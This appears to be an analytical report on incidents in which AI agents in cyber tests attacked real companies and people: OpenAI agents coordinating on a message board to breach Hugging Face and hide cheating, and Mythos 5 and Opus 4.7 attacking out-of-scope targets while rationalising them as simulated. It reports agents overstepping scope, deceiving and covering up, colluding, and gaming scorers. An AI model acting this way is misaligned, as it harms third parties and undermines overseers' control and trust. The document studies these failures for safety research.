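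An unsolvable task prolongs the run, and over a long run the model runs out of honest options. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of persistence from the effect of unsolvable tasks.

Jha and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Errors made runs two to three times as long as normal, and runs with meltdowns were longer than other runs with errors. But some of the extra length may result from the unsafe behaviour, since searching through other people's files takes time.

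They also ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and found that more thinking didn't reduce meltdowns. OpenAI's agents had much larger budgets, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but neither is evidence that a model becomes more careful when it thinks for longer.

A more direct test is to change the agent's persistence while keeping the task the same. Jha and colleagues did this in a pilot study of 80 runs with Claude Opus 4.8. In half of the runs, they switched on a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a stated goal. With this mode on, the number of unsafe behaviours rose from 39 to 52, and the number of these that succeeded rose from 26 to 35.

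In one of these runs, the agent was looking for a dataset that had never existed. When it reached a blocked website, it stopped and wrote down what it had found. The persistence mode then pushed it to continue, and it got around the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory file that later agents would read.

The pilot is too small to estimate the effect reliably, but this run shows how an instruction to keep going can lead an agent to continue unsafely when it could have stopped safely.

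In a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that ending every run after a fixed number of steps prevented meltdowns but greatly reduced useful work. In security tests, short runs may also lead testers to underestimate what a model can do.

A better option is to give the agent what Lemieux and Abouzeid call a "sanctioned exit", an approved way to stop and report that the task can't be done. The early version of Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's January incident could have used one, since it tried to abandon its task before it did any damage. An exit only helps if the model takes it, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up.

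### What the message board changed

More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so they had already spent hours among agents looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure is therefore not the chance that a typical agent would join once it found the board. Some that joined may also have taken part only briefly.

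Agents had been discussing Hugging Face since 8 July, but only about 20% of those on the board were involved by early on 11 July. Then one agent confirmed that it could extract private files, and another reproduced the method and posted it. Participation rose above 90% within hours. The timing suggests that the spread of a working method mattered more than the original suggestion.

METR's rough automated count of the messages also supports this. The count included about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, about 19,000 questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 messages that coordinated work, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait. An agent using the board could build on the progress of the most advanced agent, whereas a lone agent would have had to find the credentials and every flaw by itself.

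Some agents also acted on assignments from other agents. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which became one of the main organisers. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the newcomer.

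But METR's automated review of 100 agents that joined the attack labeled only 25 as directly assigned to it and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Most of these labels were not checked, but if they are roughly right, most agents joined without being told to, because they wanted something that Hugging Face might have.

An agent could also use other agents' behaviour as an excuse. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Lemieux and Abouzeid describe another that hesitated, then went ahead after a message from a fellow agent that had no authority to approve anything: "GO authorization arrived!"

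The agents may have deferred in this way because OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. A researcher suggested to METR that the agents may have treated requests on the board like requests made through that tool.

METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some saw no easy way to reach anyone, or thought reporting the problem wasn't part of their task. Others reported problems to the board instead, as if it were in charge.

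Agents can have a reason to cooperate even when their tasks are solvable. In June, agents left messages on public wikis. Willison infers from these messages that the agents' tasks had a time limit, which would make another agent's notes valuable. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ".

### Agents that risked their own tasks

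Some projects on the board depended on agents doing things that would probably make them fail. For example, agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked, but each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer. Some therefore left behind small programs to send information to the board when the scorer started. An agent did not benefit from leaving such a program, and a fault in the program could have ruined its score.

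In more drastic experiments, some agents hoped to replace their targets with easier versions, so they needed to find out what happened when a target went down. An agent that shut down its own target could not restore it. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another volunteer agreed to try to force its own machine to restart and promised to report the result. It never reported back, and within minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

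Long-running agents tried to recruit others that had little of their budget left, and they could be pushy. One agent agreed to take down its target, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent's own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent appears to have gone through with it.

The apparently altruistic volunteers often believed they had little to lose. Many had seen the calculated flag for their task and wrongly thought that a scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run early, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that first proposed leaving programs behind for the scorer deleted its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

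The agents seem to have been inclined to help each other, and the little effort it took doesn't fully explain why they did. METR also found that many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and it found little sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

The agents also overwrote each other's work, raised false alarms and argued about who was in charge of what. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and carried it out when nobody replied. METR doubts that a single agent could have reached some of the group's milestones, but it couldn't tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents.

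### Refusals and vetoes

At least one agent refused to join the attack. It worked out that another agent was probably behind the malicious datasets on Hugging Face, described this as malicious activity, and decided to stay away. Lemieux and Abouzeid also quote a refusal published by OpenAI, in which an agent called the attack "clearly unethical".

A second agent had a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key that way because of the ethical risks, but it kept using its stolen credentials for other things.

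Contact could also restrain an agent. One agent found that it could send email from a system the group had taken over, and it considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It was unsure whether this was acceptable, so it asked on the board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had itself found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract the company's data.

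Refusal can spread between agents the same way an attack can. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment at Anthropic in which a Claude agent declined to invent new ways for models to misbehave. Later agents that shared a notebook with it also declined. The usual measurements looked normal, and staff took three days to notice.

The effect of contact between agents therefore depends heavily on which agents are already there. The board at OpenAI filled up with stuck agents because they were the ones with a reason to look for help. A new agent found thousands of messages about cheating and very few objections.

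### Why most agents stayed out of it

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the main board and about 700 joined the attack. If it launched 20,000, the lowest number that counts as "tens of thousands", and spread them evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. Even if every agent on the board was in this group, the other 3,200 or so never used it. With 50,000 agents, that number would be about 9,800.

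Some of the other agents may well have tried to cheat alone and failed. METR's transcripts might not show this, because they cover only agents that used the board or showed signs of involvement in the attack. The part of the package service that held the board also contained almost 19 million other entries. Based on a random sample, METR believes that over 90% of these came from agents trying to cheat on cyber tasks, though agents on the board may have created most of them.

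But most agents with an unsolved task didn't attack Hugging Face. Some probably ran out of budget before they found the board, and some had finished before the attack began. Lemieux and Abouzeid draw a comparison with theories of human crime. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal sometimes invent their own means when they lack legitimate ones. Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin later added that people can do this only if illegitimate means are available to them. An agent that never saw the board was as unable to reach its goal as the others, but it had no existing attack to join.

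Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the incidents have the structure this theory describes, since the theory can't show what an agent wants. Opportunity doesn't fully explain the incidents, because the agents that refused had also read about the attack.

Some agents didn't take part in the attack, so blocked tasks, long runs and contact between agents don't guarantee one, but they can still help cause it. Similarly, ice causes crashes, and clearing it reduces them, even though most drivers on an icy road don't crash. Researchers can measure the effect of one condition by removing it, keeping the others the same, and seeing how far the rate of harm falls.

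Jha and colleagues have answered this question for simple errors and, through a pilot study, have a first answer for persistence. The evidence on contact between agents is weaker because it comes from observing agents that had found the board on their own. Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest comparing solved and unsolved tasks under identical safeguards, and agents with and without a shared channel. Researchers could also seed some boards with objections to test whether refusals spread as easily as attacks.

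Contact between agents isn't necessary for an agent to attack a real company, since each of Anthropic's agents worked alone. But it helps explain how the Hugging Face attack became so much larger than the others.

An unsolvable task doesn't force an agent to attack. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's production set-up could make attacks on outside infrastructure far rarer. The choice of model also matters, since Mythos 5 did severe harm much more often than the other models Anthropic gave the same unsolvable task.

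## Hallucination and honest mistakes

Some of the agents may have been wrong about where they were or what they were allowed to do. Of the explanations that place part of the cause in the model, this is the most charitable, because an agent that sincerely mistakes a real company for part of an exercise should stop once it learns the truth. This explanation fits Claude Opus 4.7 fairly well and explains one of the strangest features of the Hugging Face attack, but it is a poor fit for cases where an agent had good information and carried on.

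### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model starts by learning to predict text, which makes it good at producing plausible statements whether or not they are true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors follow from the statistics of prediction, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument turns a text generator into a judge, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that can't separate valid statements from invalid ones in this way will also generate invalid ones. Leaving out two correction terms, which are small for questions like this one, the result is:

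rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model needs the date itself in its training text. Many facts appear there only once. If that is true of 20% of birthdays, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

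"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, then giving one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure loses one point on average by answering.

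Human ratings can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an honest admission of uncertainty.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues respond to such claims by arguing that a model could avoid hallucination if it answered a fixed set of questions and otherwise said "I don't know". Both can be right, because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know".

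Capture-the-flag tasks usually have the same all-or-nothing scoring, so the pressure to guess could plausibly carry over to them. But Kalai and colleagues studied answers to questions, not decisions about which systems to attack.

### How one false statement can steer a long run

If a chatbot gets a date wrong and the conversation ends there, the error does little damage. But an agent that makes a false statement rereads it at every later step, alongside the results of its commands.

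Suppose the agent attacking Quillmoor Haulage writes at step 20 that the firm's public website is a copy made for the exercise. At step 60 it finds customer records and takes them for invented data. At step 150 its log has grown too long, so it writes a summary, which includes the claim about the website but not the weak reason for it. From then on, the agent can't easily tell that the claim was a guess.

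Similarly, Anthropic's internal research model had decided by action 628, after about 50,000 tokens of deliberation, that the internet it had reached was a sealed replica. It then mistook the machines near its original target for other competitors' targets. It didn't recognise a real company until action 1,238.

Anthropic reran this model from the point where it had recognised the company, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning. The model always backed off within ten actions after a statement that the internet was real, and never did after a statement that it was simulated. It backed off in 5.5% of reruns with nothing inserted and 14% with a neutral sentence. A single sentence can therefore greatly change what the model does, at least soon after it is inserted.

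True statements can quickly lose their effect on a model's behavior. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% if the model took one more turn first, and 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

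These experiments suggest that an early error lasts because the agent keeps acting on it and restating it, while a correction appears once and then falls further back in the context. But the experiments are short, and a better test would plant a false statement near the start of a run and track it for hundreds of steps.

### Four kinds of error

People use "hallucination" for several different mistakes, which have different remedies.

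| Error | Case | What should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a fact | DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays | Checking a source, or admitting ignorance |
| Believing a false prompt | Anthropic's statement that Claude had no internet access | A true prompt, or clear evidence that the prompt is wrong |
| Drawing a reasonable but wrong inference | OpenAI's agents expecting a check of their transcripts | Information about how the test really worked |
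| Misreading the scope | Opus 4.7 attacking a company with a familiar name | Evidence about who had given permission |

Invented facts seem to have played only a small part in the incidents. The closest example is Opus 4.7's suggestion, when Anthropic questioned it, that the real company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. Nobody had told the model about one, but it presented this as a likely explanation and usually said it was unsure, so it was more open about guessing than DeepSeek-V3.

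The false prompt matters more. In July, Anthropic called Claude's resulting belief that it was in a simulation "arguably" reasonable, and thought Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had told it that it had internet access.

This is a fair defence of an agent's first few steps onto the internet, but it gets weaker as the evidence builds up. Within about four actions of finding the company's website, Opus 4.7 wrote that it was real. Agents can also behave this way without a false prompt. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the agent still tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project.

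### The transcript check that did not exist

OpenAI's agents could calculate the correct flags but withheld them because they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's scorer did not do. The iTnews headline *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* suggests that the agents were delusional, and at least one reader of METR's report called their belief a confabulation, meaning an invention they took for fact. Another reader objected that the check appears in the benchmark's published code, so it was reasonable to expect it.

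The objection is right about the check. Wang and colleagues describe it in the ExploitGym paper, which one agent cited on the message board. In their experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes under the check. Human experts reviewed 58 of the two AI judges' decisions. They agreed with one judge every time and found two mistakes by the other. An agent that had read the paper had good reason to think a calculated flag would fail, especially as its instructions also warned against other approaches.

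Some of the agents' other beliefs had less support. For example, they thought that merely having seen a calculated flag would disqualify them. The paper describes a judge that decides whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability, not whether the agent had seen the flag. The reader who defended the agents says that the published code does penalise an agent that first sees the flag by an unintended route. If so, this belief was a fair inference too.

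The agents' assumptions about their own reasoning are harder to defend. METR found that the agents were keen to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their chain of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could read both. One agent made the convenient guess that its reasoning might not be recorded, writing, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

Without the mistake about the scorer, most of the agents would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. But submitting the calculated flags would still have been cheating, and the mistake doesn't explain why the agents were willing to break into another company. Some had recognised that the attack might be unauthorised, and it was.

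### Opus 4.7 and the company with a familiar name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions before turning to a real company with almost the same name and taking its users' email addresses and chat histories.

Anthropic stopped the transcript at various points and asked the model about its situation. In 89% of its answers, the model agreed that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked it to weigh three explanations, it gave an average chance of 47% that a real company had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that the system had been built for the exercise, and 25% that the system belonged to an unrelated company.

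The model also found accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. If so, the model may have taken traces of those agents' mistakes as evidence that the company was part of the exercise.

To find out what the attack depended on, Anthropic edited the transcript and reran the model.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
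|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A firm note to the model that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages look like fractions of 48 runs. If so, the registration record changed the outcome of one run, which makes sense because the model already knew the company was real. The notice changed the outcome of about 22 runs, far too many to put down to chance.

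The most obvious explanation is that Opus 4.7 attacked because it thought it had permission, and mostly stopped because it learned otherwise. But it may have stopped because the notice and the note were also prohibitions, which a model might obey without ever having sincerely believed it had permission. A cleaner experiment would remove the reason for the belief without forbidding anything, for example by adding a page that shows the two companies have no connection.

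The mistake was also careless. In reruns, Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the permission didn't cover it. Those questions gave the model no new facts, so it already had the information it needed to correct itself.

The early version of Opus 4.6 was no more curious. It had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. In 87% of its later reasoning passages, it described the outside systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and it never questioned whether it had permission. Unlike Opus 4.7, it said it was authorised every time Anthropic asked.

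### Vulnerabilities that nobody has confirmed

Models also misjudge whether a program has an exploitable weakness, which is what these tests measure. Some of the best evidence comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations.

In May 2026, somebody with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl for the project. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and very few of those were false.

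The model had mostly described the program accurately but misjudged what the behaviour meant for security. This is quite different from the junk curl used to receive. Stenberg, in *High-Quality Chaos*, says the project closed its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, because of worthless AI-generated reports. Since March 2026 the quality has been high, and the team confirms about 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, which still leaves roughly five unconfirmed reports for every confirmed one. Reports now arrive more than once a day, four to five times as often as in 2024, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

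A professional review can also have a low rate of confirmed vulnerabilities. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, listed 22 issues. As of Stenberg's weekly update of June 12, 2026, the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. Human experts also change their minds. In his update of April 18, 2026, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability and then deciding it was just a bug.

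A working exploit can settle much of this. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark built from pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, the agent submits an input meant to trigger the vulnerability, and the grader runs it on both versions. If the repaired version also fails, the grader rejects the input because it has hit some other problem. A diagnostic tool also checks that the failure is the right one and not an ordinary crash.

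The agent must then show that the weakness is exploitable by using it to retrieve a secret flag from a separate machine. The flag is new each time, and the vulnerable program has no permission to read it, so the agent can't succeed just by describing a plausible attack. Like ExploitGym, CyberBinGym also checks how the agent got the flag.

With this method, a failed attempt doesn't prove a program is safe, and someone has to write a repair before the grader can compare two versions. The method also can't determine what a program should allow. The three documented shortcomings in curl wouldn't have been vulnerabilities even if they were easy to reproduce.

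An agent cannot check whether a target is in scope by attacking it. Opus 4.7 could find out within seconds whether an attack on the company worked, but success did not show whether the model had permission. To learn that, it would have had to reread its instructions or ask a person.

### Testing the explanation

If the agents were only confused, they should sometimes have mistaken a simulated target for a real one and stopped unnecessarily. The incidents can't show how often this happened, because an agent that stops doesn't attack anyone, so its mistake is rarely investigated.

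Opus 4.7 seems to make some mistakes of this kind. ExploitGym (Wang et al.) reports that it often gave up early after deciding that a vulnerability wasn't exploitable. It succeeded on seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15, so some of those decisions were probably wrong. The decisions were about exploitability, not permission, but they suggest that the model doesn't always reach the conclusion that lets it continue.

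Honest mistakes can also tend in the same direction if the evidence is misleading. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company, and the shared name is enough to explain why. The direction of the errors is therefore a weak test of whether they were honest, unless investigators also know what the evidence should have suggested.

Correcting the mistake and seeing what the agent does next is more informative. Opus 4.7 mostly passes this test, apart from the reservation about prohibitions. Anthropic's research model partly passes. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked targets on it. But it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated, where it could make the same mistake again.

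Mythos 5 does much worse, because such evidence rarely stopped it unless it was completely explicit.

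## Motivated reasoning: did the models act because they thought the targets were simulated?

During its attacks, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its targets were part of a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and said Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. Later experiments make this explanation hard to accept for Mythos 5, because the model usually kept attacking even when new evidence changed what it wrote about the target. The explanation fits Anthropic's internal research model better, since that model stopped when it accepted that its surroundings were real.

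### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's July account listed the Mythos 5 incident as a case of false belief, but it already contained evidence against that explanation. Anthropic reported that early in the run, the model had written that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the identity of the websites it visited, and because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic wrote that Claude had "convinced itself".

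On 31 August, Anthropic linked the incidents to motivated reasoning and recklessness, two tendencies it had already described in safety reports on its models. It wrote only that the models "may have" interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing the targets were simulated. Nine days later, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July explanation and presented both tendencies as findings. Motivated reasoning, which Anthropic now called "biased reasoning", means interpreting evidence to justify continuing, while recklessness means continuing despite possible harm.

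A model can be reckless without motivated reasoning, and the reverse. When investigators stopped the run at action 81 and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, its answer was 5%. That estimate was much too low, and motivated reasoning may explain why. But even if the estimate had been fair, a 5% risk of attacking strangers is far too high to take for a flag in a test. The model was therefore reckless whether or not its stated belief was sincere.

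### What Mythos 5 could have recognised

When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results from the run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be probably real. During the run, the model clearly labelled results as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It described them as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether they were real in the other 27%.

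This comparison is somewhat unfair to the original agent, which had read a prompt stating that it was in a simulation without internet access. The copies saw each result without that context. A sensible agent would need a lot of evidence before it stopped believing its instructions.

Even an agent that strongly believes it is in a simulation wouldn't need an enormous amount of evidence to change its mind. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that everything it can reach is simulated, then sees ten independent results that are each twice as likely on the real internet. The odds that the internet is real go from 1:99 to 1,024:99, or about 91%. The agent can resist this conclusion by supposing that the testers built a perfect copy of the internet, which would produce the same results. But a perfect copy is far less likely than an ordinary simulation, so the agent should have given it a very low probability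 from the start.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real. Anthropic found five places where the model responded to signs that the environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful in itself, so these cases are only weak evidence that the model didn't care whether the environment was real.

In answers to follow-up questions, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible effect on real systems about 88% of the time shortly after it committed to publishing the package, at around action 70. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. Over the same period, the model had dealt with real email providers and real payment services, which should have made it more likely to acknowledge a possible real effect.

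The figure then jumped to about 40% after the agent's record was condensed for the second time. Condensing the record changed the text the model read but not its surroundings, so Mythos 5's view of reality apparently depended heavily on how much of its own earlier reasoning it was reading.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it took this back and insisted that everything was simulated. For example, when asked to justify its 5% estimate, it called the number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence about the target. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases.

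Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Motivated reasoning doesn't require such awareness, in people or in models.

### Whether the stated belief drove the attack

A biased belief can still cause an action. Anthropic tested whether this one did by rerunning Mythos 5 from two points early in the run, adding signs that the internet was either real or fake, and letting it continue for five turns each time.

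At action 67, just before the model committed to its plan, signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action 58, when the model was still exploring, it acted outside the sandbox in between 74% and 89% of reruns whichever signs it saw, and Anthropic found that the signs had no significant effect. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

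If the model had been attacking because of this belief, such a large change in what it wrote should have visibly changed what it did. The reruns were too short to show whether the model would have stopped later, but they are strong evidence against the July explanation.

Some evidence did change Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic also tried adding a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, the model never continued along its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It apparently treated any doubt about whether the machine was real as permission to continue.

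Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag task, in which Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, fits this reading. In 76% of the harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. So the model always had some belief that excused the harm, but which belief it had varied. (In this experiment the surroundings really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was at least correct.)

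### The research model, which did respond to its own conclusions

Anthropic's research model was also biased, but less so. While it debated at length whether the internet was real, it read 31% of the evidence as pointing to reality, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. A fresh copy read 66% of the same evidence as pointing to reality. When Anthropic replayed the debate, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

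The model had some reason to doubt that the target was real. A well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies arrived faster than seemed possible over a real connection, so an honest investigator might also have been unsure.

Anthropic's experiments with sentences inserted into this model's reasoning showed that its conclusions affected what it did. Anthropic also added an instruction allowing the model to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When its target had just gone down, the model used this option within four turns in every rerun. When it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in 40% of reruns.

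The research model was also more willing to admit its bias. When asked directly, it admitted at least some bias every time and fully admitted it in 60% of answers. The question was leading, since it described the model's double standard and then asked whether that was biased. But Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when Anthropic questioned it at a key point in its own run, so models don't simply agree with whatever an investigator suggests.

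Anthropic asked the research model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

### Weak evidence from activations

If Mythos 5 privately doubted its own claims, its internal activity might show this. Anthropic looked at 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), explanations generated from the model's activations indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't. Activity associated with words such as "perhaps" was also slightly more common in sentences that called the environment simulated, appearing at 11.6% of positions compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

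These results could reflect hidden doubt, or they could reflect details in the text, since a real payment page looks real however the model describes it. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive. It would help to know how often the same tool produces a "real" reading when the environment is fake.

The research model showed similar hints of motivated reasoning. Ten of its 210 answers in which it refused in principle but continued in practice showed stable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable signs of it in the answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. With only ten cases, this adds little to the evidence from the model's behaviour.

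### AISI's test of the attack on GitHub

In AISI's test, there was no false prompt to explain why Mythos 5 called a real software maintainer a simulated "persona".

Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the attack from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence to the agent's summary. They tested nine levels of evidence, with 25 runs of up to 50 turns at each level. Some of the evidence was indirect, such as a note that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise. Other additions stated outright that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets or that the attack would affect real people.

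With about four additions, Mythos 5 started to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every run observed, even with all 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the agent to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

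Two details of the design make these results slightly less damning. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and the edited summary still contained the agent's ranked list of next steps, which included further approaches to the maintainer. The model was therefore reading a plan to attack alongside reasons not to. In at least one run, it noticed this contradiction and reasoned about it. A careful agent would have chosen caution, but the summary was not neutral.

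A single clear statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's reruns, while blunt statements in AISI's didn't. The placement of the statements may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model had read. AISI's statements were scattered through a long summary, and Anthropic's tests show that a warning becomes much less effective within a few turns. The explicit prohibition stopped 22 of 25 runs, but a model should leave strangers alone without being told to.

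Anthropic's separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), appeared on 23 October, the same day as AISI's findings, and covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of scope. According to Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, and the failings included dishonesty as well as overreach. In September, Anthropic had reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in Anthropic's own four incidents. At AISI, the agent denied that its code was malicious, edited its earlier posts and left messages for other agents. Believing that the maintainer was simulated might explain why a model would deceive him, but the agent tried to cover up its actions in public, in front of other people who had noticed the malware.

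### Arguments that all pointed the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 defended its claim that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when they asked models whether the maintainer was real.

The most common argument, which appeared in 90% of the answers counted, was that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence either way. Another common argument was that an invitation to contribute to the project was bait.

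Other arguments were circular. The model reasoned that a fair exercise must have a solution, that other routes looked blocked, and that the testers would never send it to attack a real stranger. It concluded that the maintainer couldn't be a real stranger. This argument works only if attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which is what the model needed to show. In a few answers, the model cited a post it had written itself as evidence that the testers were behind the account.

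All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the attack continue. AISI's case for motivated reasoning is based largely on this pattern. The case is weakened by the fact that the researchers knew the maintainer was real, since people notice bad arguments more quickly when they know the conclusion is false. Some of the errors may also be honest. A model whose training data ends before 2026 could sincerely find the date odd, although Järviniemi and colleagues count this argument as invalid because Mythos 5 came out in June 2026.

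Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, which suggests that it wasn't simply bad at weighing evidence. When the researchers let models investigate the maintainer for several turns before answering, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated every time, while the others often concluded that the maintainer was real.

The timing of Mythos 5's claims that the maintainer was simulated is also hard to explain as honest error. In the 25 runs with all 16 additions, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it made the claim more often and gave more invalid arguments. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned during those runs and found net evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, no net evidence in six, and evidence in favour in one.

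### The same temptation in 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios that help show whether the incident was a one-off. Each scenario named an in-scope target, and the researchers tracked how far each of eight models went towards attacking a third party, from looking into it, to creating a fake identity, to trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not going on |
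|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
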